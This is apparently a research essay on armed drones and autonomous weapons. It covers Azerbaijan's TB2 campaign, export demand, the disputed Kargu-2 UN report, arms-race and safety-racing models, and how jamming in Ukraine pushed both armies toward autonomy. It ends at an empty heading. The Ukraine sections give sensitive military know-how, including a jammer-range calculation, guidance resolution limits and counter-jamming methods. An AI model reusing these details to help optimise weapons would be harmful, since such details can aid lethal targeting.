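Azerbaijan's opening moves resembled Israel's in 1982. It had converted about 60 Antonov An-2s, light Soviet aircraft, to fly by remote control, and it used some of them as bait. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, explain that Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the decoys, which exposed their positions. Azerbaijan then attacked the radars with anti-radiation missiles and loitering munitions, while Turkish equipment jammed those that still worked. With the air defences broken up, Azerbaijan could use its TB2s to hunt for tanks and artillery.

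In the first phase of the war, Azerbaijan's drones destroyed around 60 air-defence systems, mostly old short-range ones. Many of the Armenian systems dated from the 1960s and 1970s and had trouble tracking small, slow aircraft. Others detected the TB2s but could not reach their altitude, and had no good way to pass the target to a battery that could. Observers could confirm only two TB2 shootdowns by the Armenians. Better jammers and newer Russian-made missiles later brought down some drones, but the Armenians had too few of them and fielded them too late.

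Azerbaijan was also much richer than Armenia. In 2000 each country spent roughly $150 million on defence. By 2020 Azerbaijan, with its income from natural gas, was spending $2.2 billion, while Armenia was spending $638 million. Turkey supplied Azerbaijan with drones, other equipment, training and advice, and some sources say Turkish commanders oversaw the drone campaign. Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors flew the TB2s, because Azerbaijan had ordered them only about three months before the war.

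Azerbaijan used Harpies in the attacks on the air defences, along with the Harop, a related Israeli munition. It therefore used a weapon that selects its own targets, at least by the Pentagon's definition. But the TB2, whose crews chose every target, got most of the attention. This makes Nagorno-Karabakh much better evidence about the demonstration effect of drones in general than about the demonstration effect of autonomy.

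The war impressed foreign officers. A German military institute concluded in 2021 that the German armed forces would hardly have stood a chance against an enemy equipped like Azerbaijan. Germany agreed to buy armed drones the next year, after a long public debate about their ethics. Russia had invaded Ukraine by then, so Azerbaijan's example may not have been the only reason.

### What a combat record is worth to the seller

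Only a few foreign customers had ordered the TB2 before the autumn of 2020, among them Qatar and Ukraine. Between the end of the Karabakh war and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Poland ordered 24, Ukraine ordered another 24 and Niger signed a contract. Morocco, Turkmenistan and Kyrgyzstan also took delivery in 2021. A delegation from Kazakhstan reportedly visited a Turkish drone base in late 2020, and a year later Turkey announced a contract to supply Kazakhstan with Ankas, another Turkish drone. Six more countries acquired their first military drones in 2022, and all six chose the TB2.

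CNAS credits this growth to good press from Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and to Turkey's short delivery times. It also says that loitering munitions, which had existed since the late 1980s, attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully. This is better evidence of a demonstration effect than the TB2's sales, because customers could buy loitering munitions for decades before interest in them grew. But the TB2 and loitering munitions became popular in the same few years, when several wars were driving demand for drones of all kinds, and CNAS does not measure how much their combat record contributed.

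Price is a rival explanation. International Crisis Group's *Türkiye's Growing Drone Exports* (2024) says the TB2 generally costs less or performs better than its competitors. Croatia paid about $95 million for six, roughly $16 million each, including weapons, maintenance and training. Canada is paying $1.8 billion for 11 American SkyGuardians, more than $160 million each, including ground stations and first weapons. The SkyGuardian is bigger and more capable, and the packages differ, but a small country could not afford the American price, whatever the drone's combat record.

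Sellers also differ in the conditions they set. The United States long limited its exports under the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which supplier states restrict sales of missiles and large drones. It loosened its reading of the rules in July 2020 but still exported few armed drones. That month it approved a sale of Reapers to the United Arab Emirates, which the Biden administration then suspended. In September 2022 Turkish sources told Reuters that the Emirates had received 20 TB2s. The Emirates kept asking for the American drones, so the TB2's combat record had apparently not made it their first choice.

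Wars at home also created demand. Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Nigeria were all fighting insurgents when they bought TB2s, and they would have needed some kind of strike aircraft even if Azerbaijan had lost. Drone Wars UK's *Proliferation of armed drones continues apace resulting in numerous civilian casualties* counted just over 40 operators and found that 15 had used these drones for strikes inside their own borders, more than had used them abroad. Other buyers seem to have wanted patrol aircraft or prestige. The Maldives flies its TB2s over the sea, and Turkmenistan has shown its TB2s in parades, though it is unclear whether they are operational.

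The war in Ukraine offers a rough test of whether a drone's performance in combat affects its sales. Ukrainian TB2s struck Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but Russian air defences recovered, and the drones have rarely been seen in action since that August. Croatia, Kenya, Romania and others still signed contracts or took delivery in the following years, which suggests that they did not want the TB2 for fighting a modern army. Many buyers probably never expected to face Russian-style air defences, so footage of a TB2 destroying an isolated vehicle was relevant evidence for them.

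Combat experience alone doesn't sell drones, either. Chinese models were used in combat in Iraq, Nigeria, Yemen and Libya, yet Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reports that China's exports tailed off as Turkey took the market. Several Chinese drones had crashed in Yemen and Algeria, and Jordan put its six CH-4s up for sale because it was dissatisfied with them. Isolating the effect of the TB2's combat record would require comparing drones of similar price and availability that performed differently in battle, or finding out what buyers were planning before the autumn of 2020. Without that evidence, the most plausible reading is that the TB2's success in combat drew attention to a drone that was already cheap and easy to obtain.

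### The Kargu-2 report

The TB2 had become known for its use in Libya a few months before the war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Turkey was helping the internationally recognised government in Tripoli against forces loyal to General Khalifa Haftar, who was backed by Russia and the United Arab Emirates. In March 2021 the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya published a 548-page report (United Nations, 2021), and one passage led to headlines about killer robots.

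The passage describes the retreat of Haftar's forces from Tripoli in 2020. The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", of which it named the Kargu-2 as an example, "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops, as did further loitering munitions. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

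The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself by analysing images from its camera. Its maker, STM, advertised learning algorithms that could respond to targets including vehicles and people. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, stresses this difference from the Harpy, which looks for radar signals. Civilians rarely emit such signals, but a Kargu-2 that chose which people to attack would have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer with a rifle.

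The panel did not establish that an autonomous strike had happened. The word "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted drones or autonomous ones struck any particular convoy, and "remotely engaged" suggests a person at the controls. A weapon that can attack without a data link may still have had one when it attacked. The passage gives no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike. A footnote to the whole account of the fighting lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media, so a reader cannot tell which source supports the claim about programming.

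Some press accounts overstated the evidence by misreading the next paragraph, which mentions "significant casualties". The Verge took these to be Haftar's troops, but the phrase refers to the Pantsir S-1s, the Russian-made air-defence vehicles that the drones were destroying.

Experts disagreed about what to infer from the report. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, told The Verge that it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said we don't know that it did. He added that the same battle involved howitzers and long-range rockets, which makes it harder to attribute deaths to one weapon. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone attacked targets autonomously and said an operator had to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. The Turkish official İsmail Demir also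 rejected the claim and said that Turkey's armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. Both men had an obvious interest in denying it, and neither statement proves what operators did in the field.

Physical evidence might not show whether the drone attacked autonomously, because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 attacking on its own looks exactly like one under manual control. An investigator would need the drone's software settings, records of its communications, or a candid account from its operator. Even if the drone did attack on its own, calling the episode the first use of an autonomous weapon in war is misleading, because defensive guns and radar-hunting munitions already met the definition. The new element would be a machine that picked out human beings by their appearance.

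### Whether drones had changed war

By 2021 many commentators were calling drones revolutionary. Calcara and colleagues dispute the claims that drones evade air defences and so favour the attacker, that they let weak forces match strong ones, and that they make close combat unnecessary. They argue that aircraft and air defences have competed since the 1960s to find each other and avoid being found, and that success depends on jamming, decoys, good sensors and skilled crews. Drones are slow, and without that support a competent defender can shoot them down.

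Libya is perhaps the best evidence that a drone's success depends on the forces supporting it, because the same drone both failed and succeeded there. The UN panel reports that at the end of 2019 Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems easily destroyed the government's TB2s in the air. Turkey then sent frigates with air-defence missiles, more missiles and guns on land, a jamming system called Koral and military advisers. Within months the TB2s, which had changed little, were helping to destroy the Pantsirs.

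In the Syrian province of Idlib in early 2020, Turkish forces located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones, jammed air-defence radars with the Koral system, and attacked with drones and artillery. When the Syrians stopped using phones and sent messages on paper, Turkey abruptly lost much of its advantage. In Nagorno-Karabakh, drones gave an advantage to Azerbaijan, the richer state, which also sent special forces deep behind Armenian lines to mark targets with lasers.

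The argument has held up well for large drones. Ukrainian TB2s disappeared from the front once Russia had organised its air defences, and Lawfare quotes a Ukrainian pilot who put the chance that Russia would shoot down an American Gray Eagle at 90%. But the article covers only large, reusable drones, so it does not settle what thousands of small FPV drones or one-way attack drones such as the Shahed-136 can do. A later restatement, *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023), is also limited to large drones and calls them an evolution in warfare.

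*The drone revolution?* argues that the sceptics have looked at the wrong wars. It accepts that drones are ordinary weapons in a conventional war between two industrial armies, which use many other weapons, but argues that they can decide civil wars and foreign interventions. In 2021 Tigrayan rebels advanced to within about 80 miles of Ethiopia's capital before the government acquired armed drones, destroyed the rebels' supply lines and drove them back north. In Yemen the Houthi movement, which had no air force, attacked Saudi Arabia with more than 350 drones between 2015 and 2022, and Saudi Arabia ended its campaign and made peace with the Houthis' sponsor, Iran.

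The Ethiopian case fits the sceptics' theory easily. The drones helped a government with more resources against rebels who could do little against aircraft. The Houthi case is harder to reconcile with the theory because the drones helped the weaker side put pressure on a rich kingdom with modern air defences. But the Houthis also launched about 1,000 rockets and missiles, needed Iranian parts and expertise, and faced an opponent whose ground campaign had already stalled. The drones were a cheap way to keep up the attacks, but calling them a "magic bullet", as the article does, is an exaggeration.

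Drones may also matter without deciding who wins. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos argue that drones make wars longer, deadlier and harder to settle, and more likely to draw in outsiders. They cite data showing that 40 states used drones in 2023, up from 16 in 2018, while the number of armed groups that launched a drone attack rose from six to 91. Calcara and colleagues' case studies examine who gains the advantage in battle, so they cannot rule out these effects. Drones could also keep spreading even if they bring no lasting advantage, because an army may feel that it cannot do without a weapon simply because its enemies have it, as with gas in the First World War.

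## From 2012 to 2021: the predicted race in autonomous weapons and its critics

More than five years before the UN panel reported on the Kargu-2, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that autonomous weapons would set off an arms race. The letter was released that July at an AI conference. By mid-January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

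The signatories wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". They expected autonomous weapons to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because every significant military power could mass-produce them without costly or scarce raw materials. They expected the weapons to then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords too. The signatories wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

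The letter predicts both a race between major powers and a spread to everyone else, but the point about raw materials mainly supports the spread. Drones can spread without a race. Many buyers of the Turkish TB2, for example, were fighting insurgents rather than a rival state. The Harpy fits the signatories' definition of an autonomous weapon, yet no global race followed its sale to China in 1994. The signatories were thinking of more versatile machines, such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet certain criteria. Even so, the Harpy's history suggests that a race depends on how useful the weapon is, and the letter did not discuss how armies would learn how useful these weapons are.

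### The pull of speed and the fear of losing control

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gave a fuller argument for expecting a race. A remotely piloted drone has to send pictures to its operator and wait for a command. An autonomous drone saves the transmission time and the operator's decision time, which could be decisive against a slower opponent. Each side therefore has a reason to remove the operator if it expects the other to do so.

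In March 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". As in the stag hunt of game theory, Work preferred restraint on both sides but feared that the United States would be the only one to practise it.

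Altmann and Sauer also expected autonomy to spread easily because it is largely software, which people can copy or steal. Civilian industry was already making the sensors cheaper. The price of lidar, the laser sensor in many self-driving cars, had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars. They thought any country developing armed drones could obtain autonomous weapons of some military value, and they counted ten such countries in 2016, up from two in 2001. Their prediction seems right for crude weapons. But a stolen program may perform badly against targets and terrain it was not built for, and many states that bought ordinary drones had trouble using them.

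Altmann and Sauer worried most about a crisis in which two swarms of autonomous drones operate close together. The software would have to react to signs of attack within a fraction of a second, and it might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Nobody could test the encounter beforehand. In a similar interaction in 2011, the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers noticed. Stock exchanges have automatic "circuit breakers" that suspend trading when prices move too fast, but no authority can suspend a war. During the Cold War, people had time to recognise false alarms because even a fast nuclear missile took ten minutes or more to arrive. Altmann and Sauer accept that this kind of escalation could occur only if both sides had autonomous weapons.

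Michael Horowitz, who developed the theory of adoption capacity, discussed autonomous weapons in his 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the article, reports that he focused on two of their characteristics: they may speed up operations and may reduce human control over choices in battle. Commanders want the speed but have good reason to dislike the loss of control. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his observation that fighting at machine speed can bring defeat sooner as well as victory. Fear of a very quick defeat could make a government hesitate to hand over control, or it could lead the government to automate or even strike first to avoid being the slower side.

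Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article mainly about nuclear weapons, that armed forces are often conservative about new capabilities. He distinguishes "hype periods", when people overestimate how well a technology works, from "trust gaps", when they underestimate it. A combat trial can correct either mistake, but it can also create one, as when German officers in 1917 judged all British tanks by an unarmoured one.

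Scharre made a similar point in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that armies are conservative partly because they never really know what will work until they fight, and that the "ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield". If so, the predicted race may depend on combat use more than the 2015 letter implied. Rivals could develop autonomous weapons for years while their commanders hesitated to use them, then change course after one war showed that they worked.

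### What a war could change in Richardson's model

Richardson's equations can show how a convincing war might affect two rival countries that are only watching it. In the earlier example, two identical countries had a reaction strength of 1, a fatigue of 2 and a grievance of 10, and each settled at an arms level of 10. Here, that level represents their autonomous weapons. The war could make each country react more strongly to the other's weapons, make the weapons less of a burden, or give each country more reason to arm regardless of what its rival has. The numbers below are illustrative.

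| Change after the war | Where both countries settle | Level after one unit of time | Where a country with no rival settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Reaction rises from 1 to 1.5 | 20 | 13.9 | 5 |
| Fatigue falls from 2 to 1.25 | 40 | 16.6 | 8 |
| Grievance rises from 10 to 15 | 15 | 13.2 | 7.5 |

The settling points come from the earlier formula g/(a − k). A country with no rival has nothing to react to, so it settles at g/a.

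Stronger reaction means that a general staff that used to pay little attention to its neighbour's drones now treats each one as a serious threat. Its plans would refer to the number of drones the neighbour has, and its purchases would follow the neighbour's. Lower fatigue could mean that wartime factories have brought down the price, or that the finance ministry and the voters no longer object. Purchases would then rise even if the neighbour had bought nothing new. Higher grievance could mean that the war has revived a border dispute or convinced the government that invasion is possible. The government would then probably buy more shells and air defences as well as more drones.

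These causes are hard to tell apart at first. Stronger reaction and higher grievance both start the countries arming at the same rate, and after one unit of time the levels have only diverged to 13.9 and 13.2. States without a rival are more informative. If they also buy more autonomous weapons after the war, stronger reaction cannot explain their purchases. Either the weapons have become easier to afford or these states have found other reasons to want them.

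If the war both raises reaction to 1.5 and lowers fatigue to 1.25, the stability condition fails and the two countries arm without limit, although either change alone would have left a stable balance. If only one country reacts more strongly, it settles at 14 and its rival at 12, so the rival ends up with more weapons even though its own reaction hasn't changed. A war in which the weapon fails can slow the race, since both countries settle at about 6.7 if reaction falls to 0.5.

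If fatigue had fallen only to 1.5, the countries would have settled at 20, the same as with the stronger reaction, so the table does not show that cheaper weapons matter most. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) reach a similarly limited conclusion by other means in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. They think smaller wars probably speed up military competition in AI by demonstrating and spreading new capabilities, but stress that such judgements are about the direction of an effect and not its size.

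### Cutting safety to win

Competitors may also save time by neglecting safety, which can make even a small race dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* for teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and suggested that the model could apply to other technology races.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them, so at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

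Suppose that two such enemies compete, μ is 1 and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level, s, by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point, and each extra win is worth s. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, the risk of disaster is now one point higher. The gain and loss balance when s is one half. Neither team can then do better by changing its safety level alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general, for n teams, s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

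If everyone's capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins, but it has to cut safety far enough that its rival doesn't try to overtake it. If the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and sets its safety at s, the rival would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ to overtake, and its chance of success would then also be s − Δ. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s to the rival. The two options are equal when s = Δ/e, so a leader with a narrow advantage has to keep its safety very low.

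The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Situation | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability counts for more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |

For weapons, safety would mostly mean testing them before deployment. If armies can all buy similar parts and copy similar software, as Altmann and Sauer expected, they will differ less in skill, and an army that skips tests will gain a larger advantage. A war that increased hostility would make this worse.

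The effect of combat revealing how capable each side is is less clear. Armstrong and colleagues find that ignorance of capabilities is always safest, but that with half the enmity, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models states that are adopting a dangerous military technology. States that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, public information is less risky than private information in this model. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a state that is behind does not use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or it is not very capable. A demonstration in combat could therefore make rivals more or less careful, depending on what they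 learn about each other.

The analogy with weapons has serious weaknesses. The first powerful AI might settle the contest for good, but the first army to field an autonomous drone gets only a temporary advantage, because its enemy can copy or counter the drone. In the model only the winner's safety matters, whereas several armies can field unsafe weapons at once. A disaster in the model harms every team equally, but a drone that attacks the wrong target may well hit its own side, and Altmann and Sauer note that this danger gives armies a reason to keep people involved. Testing also improves performance, since an unreliable weapon is often useless. The teams in the model choose their level of safety only once, while an army at war can field a few weapons, see what goes wrong and correct it, as the British did with tanks.

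*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) is closer to the military case because its players go on to use the technology against each other. Tighter restrictions reduce both the risk of catastrophe and the technology's power in the contest. In every equilibrium where the players do not choose at random, they all adopt the same level of restriction, even if they weigh victory and catastrophe differently. This supports the idea that a careful army may lower its standards to match a careless one, but the model still assumes that safety makes a weapon less effective.

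### Scharre's case against the arms-race label

By the end of the 2010s, talk of an "AI arms race" was common. Foreign Policy (2019) quotes the American presidential candidate Andrew Yang, who said in a debate that the United States was potentially losing one to China. Scharre had himself used similar language in CNAS's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), which opens with the claim that militaries were "racing to build ever more autonomous drones, missiles, and cyberweapons".

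In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) argued that there was no AI arms race. He wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, rather than a weapon. Countries may well be racing to adopt it across their economies, and over the long term this could matter more for national power than any military use. Most private investment in AI does not go into weapons, so counting that investment as part of an arms race would be wrong.

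Scharre's other main argument was that spending on military AI was too low to count as an arms race. He used the definition from Michael Wallace's 1979 study, which requires two or more states to raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other, not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation and arms-race growth at more than 10%, sometimes as much as 25%. Scharre accepted that the United States and China were comparable rivals whose defence policies depended heavily on each other. But Bloomberg Government had found only about $5 billion of AI research and development in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7% of the total.

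Both arguments are stronger against claims of an "AI arms race" than against claims of a race in autonomous weapons. A loitering munition is a weapon that analysts can count, even if its software has civilian uses. The 0.7% figure is also a share of the budget at one moment, while Wallace's test concerns growth. If American spending on military AI had grown by 25% a year from that $5 billion, the first year's increase would have been $1.25 billion, less than 0.2% of the defence budget and barely detectable by Wallace's test. The test could also miss a race in quality of the kind Huntington described. Scharre did show that in 2021 nobody had good evidence of a conventional arms race in military AI, and that politicians who said otherwise were exaggerating.

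He still thought the competition could do harm. He described it as a security dilemma and shared the fear that each side would automate to keep up with the other. This could become an "arms race in speed", like the one biologists describe between predators and prey, in which both get faster and neither gains an advantage. People might then lose control of war, even though defence budgets had hardly changed.

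Scharre's more immediate concern was that armed forces would field AI systems before testing them properly. They are used to accidents, which caused almost 32% of the deaths of American service members from 2006 to 2020, and they sometimes rush development. Four V-22 Osprey aircraft crashed during development, killing 30 people. A dangerous airflow condition caused one of the crashes, which killed 19 people, and the programme had carried out only 33 of the 103 tests planned for that condition. A slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent such haste. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from first idea to first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

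These examples show that armies cut corners, but not that they do so because of a rival. The V-22's programme manager blamed a funding deadline. If budgets and schedules can produce the same haste, persuading governments that they aren't in a race will solve only part of the problem. Scharre's main recommendation, better testing, would help whatever the cause. He also wanted states to share information about how they test, explore agreements with adversaries and stop claiming that there is an AI arms race, since the claim may encourage shortcuts. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has since taken the opposite position. Lawfare quotes him as saying that military AI will be a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

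Scharre still held his view in October 2025, when he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States and China were in an "adoption competition". Both would have roughly the same AI, he said, and the advantage would go to whichever armed forces learned to use it. He thought China's army might take more risks with testing because it felt behind. He also said developers could get good test data from a conflict like the one in Ukraine, whereas systems designed in peacetime would probably perform worse than expected. A war can therefore both increase the pressure to field weapons early and provide some of the evidence needed to make them safer.

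### Evidence that would separate the two views

The two sides disagree more about whether rivals are building up their weapons in response to each other than about the dangers. Total AI spending cannot settle this because it includes logistics and office software. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* warns that, with so many possible measures, selective choice can support almost any story, so it is better to choose them before looking at the results.

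In an autonomous weapons race, both rivals' orders and production would rise for several years, well beyond earlier plans. Growth above 10% a year would not be enough evidence alone, because a new category of weapon can double from a small base. The rivals should also react to each other, such as by increasing orders after the other does or setting internal targets based on the other's numbers. If states without a serious rival expand just as fast, falling prices or the demonstration effect would be a better explanation than an arms race. Scharre's view would gain support if spending stayed close to its earlier trend and states differed mainly in how well they used similar technology.

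Hasty fielding requires separate evidence, since it can occur with or without a race. Researchers would need to know how many planned tests an army skipped, how long it took to get from prototype to field and how often the weapons failed. They would also need to know why the army skipped tests. An order to skip them because China is ahead supports the theory that competition drives down safety, but one given because the budget year is ending does not.

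If an army stops requiring human approval for attacks because the enemy's machines react faster than its operators can, that would confirm what Altmann and Sauer predicted. But an army may also stop because jamming has cut the link between operator and drone. Both sides could then automate even if neither had faced an autonomous weapon.

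## From 2022 to 2026: how jamming in Ukraine pushed both armies towards autonomy

Most of the autonomy now in use on the Ukrainian front began as a response to enemy jamming, which kept cutting the radio link between pilots and their drones shortly before impact. Operators usually reacted quickly enough but couldn't get their commands through, whereas Altmann and Sauer had expected armies to remove the operator because people react too slowly.

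### How a jammer stops a drone

An FPV drone needs two radio links, one for the pilot's commands and one for the picture from its camera. A jammer drowns out either link with noise on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the aerials are alike, the noise reaching the drone is stronger than the pilot's commands by a factor of

(jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

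Soldiers usually put the jammer on or beside whatever they want to protect. Suppose a 10-watt jammer is mounted on a vehicle, the pilot is 10 kilometres away with a 1-watt transmitter, and the drone can receive commands until the jamming is 1,000 times stronger than the pilot's signal. The pilot then loses control a kilometre short of the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone needs another 36 seconds to reach it, long enough for the vehicle to drive out of its path. Hills, relay drones and better aerials change these numbers a good deal, but the jamming the drone receives still gets stronger as it approaches the target.

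Pilots also lose drones without any jamming. CSIS lists terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth as causes. For example, a drone that dives behind a hill can lose radio contact.

### New frequencies, then cable

The cheapest way to counter jamming was to move to a frequency that the enemy's jammers didn't cover. This worked immediately, but manufacturers had to change the radio parts, and drones already in storage were stuck on the old frequency. The enemy then found the new frequency by scanning for the signal or examining the radio from a crashed drone, and built jammers to match. Soldiers usually report that a new frequency worked for a few weeks or months, though these are impressions rather than systematic measurements.

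Even so, the changes had a lasting effect, because a jammer that covers ten times as many frequencies has only a tenth of the power for each. The jammer in the example would then cut the link at about 320 metres instead of a kilometre, which leaves 11 seconds of flight. To regain its old range it would need ten times the power, which would make it heavier, drain its batteries faster and make it easier for the enemy to locate.

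A drone on a fibre-optic cable needs no radio, so jammers can't affect it. It unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre from a spool as it flies, and the fibre carries the operator's commands and the drone's video. It can also fly low behind hills without losing the connection. Ukrainian specialists examined early Russian examples in the spring of 2024, and from that August Russian crews used such drones heavily against Ukrainian supply roads in the Kursk region. Ukraine fielded its own in large numbers in 2025, so Russia's lead lasted most of a year.

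The cable also has drawbacks. A spool for 10 kilometres weighs more than a kilogram, which the drone could otherwise carry as explosive or battery. The fibre can snag or snap, and the drone can't fly further than the cable's length. Both armies have responded by hanging nets over roads, shooting the drones down and hunting their crews. A photograph in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) shows a piloted Russian drone caught in such a net in the town of Druzhkivka. These defences stop some drones, but the cable still protects drones from jamming.

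### Terminal guidance and its limits

Terminal guidance, by contrast, is designed to keep working when the radio link fails. Once the pilot has marked a vehicle, the software stores its appearance, finds it again in each new camera image and steers the drone to keep the vehicle in the middle of the picture.

In a March 2025 CSIS study, Kateryna Bondar estimated that 10 to 20% of drones hit their targets under ordinary piloting and 70 to 80% do with this kind of autonomous help. An army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. The estimates don't come from a controlled trial, but even half that improvement would justify the price of a small computer.

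Ukraine had begun to deploy one such drone, the Bumblebee, by early 2025, with funding from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026), published by the US Army War College, reports more than 1,000 combat flights by that spring and thousands since. Russian specialists who took captured Bumblebees apart praised their components and expected the technology to prove effective. Their assessment is better evidence of effectiveness than the number of flights, which does not show how many of the drones hit a target.

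The software can lose a vehicle behind smoke or trees, or confuse it with another. The pilot also has to mark the target before the link fails. If a cheap camera shows a 90-degree view across 640 pixels, a seven-metre tank a kilometre away is only two or three pixels long, too few for the pilot to recognise it or the software to follow it. At 320 metres the tank is about seven pixels long, which is still poor. An enemy who can't jam the guidance itself can still cut the link before the pilot finds a target to mark. The attacker then needs a better camera, a cable, or a drone that can find the tank by itself.

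The last option is to let the drone select its own target. The operator chooses an area, the drone navigates there by comparing the ground with stored images, and its software searches for the kinds of object it has learned to recognise. The attack can continue whenever the link fails. The drone can also transmit nothing throughout the flight, so defenders who listen for radio signals get no warning. It is too early to say how long these advantages will last. But nobody can call the drone back if it has found the wrong target, and decoys that would not fool a person may fool its software.

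### The shortage of pilots

Even without jamming, armies would have a reason to automate drones, because it would free pilots for other work. CSIS counts three to six people behind an FPV strike, but only the pilot has to be added for each extra drone. On that count, six drones attacking together need nine people: six pilots and three others who serve the whole group. If software flew all six drones from launch to impact, the attack would need only those three.

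Only a drone that flies the whole mission by itself lets one crew launch dozens at a time. Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance don't allow this, although terminal guidance reduces the work for each hit, because fewer drones miss, and may free the pilot a little sooner. CSIS concludes that software is "the only way out" of the manpower problem. Saving manpower is a more general reason for autonomy than jamming is, since it also applies to an army whose enemy has poor jammers, although a country with plenty of recruits would feel the need less than Ukraine does.

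### The Lancet and the V2U

Russia's best-known loitering munition is the Lancet, made by ZALA. It attacks artillery, radars and air-defence launchers behind the front. Ruzic reports roughly 2,800 Lancet strikes through mid-2024. Each munition cost $30,000 to $35,000, and many of the targets were worth millions.

The 77.7% hit rate that Ruzic quotes is Russia's own claim. One of the sources for the strike data, LostArmour, is a pro-Russian website that collects published videos, and crews have little reason to publish a miss. If the claimed rate is right, each hit cost between $39,000 and $45,000 in munitions. If, for every Lancet in the count, Russia launched another that missed and went unrecorded, the true rate was 39% and each hit cost $77,000 to $90,000. Even at that rate, damaging a howitzer worth several million dollars is cheap. However, a hit does not always destroy the target, and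 each strike may also need a reconnaissance drone with its own crew.

Lancets usually strike targets that another drone has found. In January 2026, a ZALA reconnaissance drone found a German-made Gepard anti-aircraft gun in the Kharkiv region and transmitted its coordinates, and a Lancet destroyed it. ZALA has also kept improving the Lancet's antennas and video transmission, which suggests that the weapon still needs an operator. Ruzic writes that Lancets carry smuggled Nvidia computers for autonomous targeting, and that Russian algorithms select targets without meaningful human review, but the article describes no strike in which a Lancet selected its own target. On this evidence, the Lancet is a semi-autonomous weapon with improving guidance.

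The V2U is a stronger candidate for full autonomy. Ukraine's military intelligence service described this small winged attack drone in June 2025 and said its main feature was that it could search for and select targets by itself. It carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras, and appeared to navigate by matching the view below with stored images. Wreckage can show that a drone had this equipment, but it is harder to tell from wreckage how often the drone chose a target without help.

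### What has attacked without a human choice

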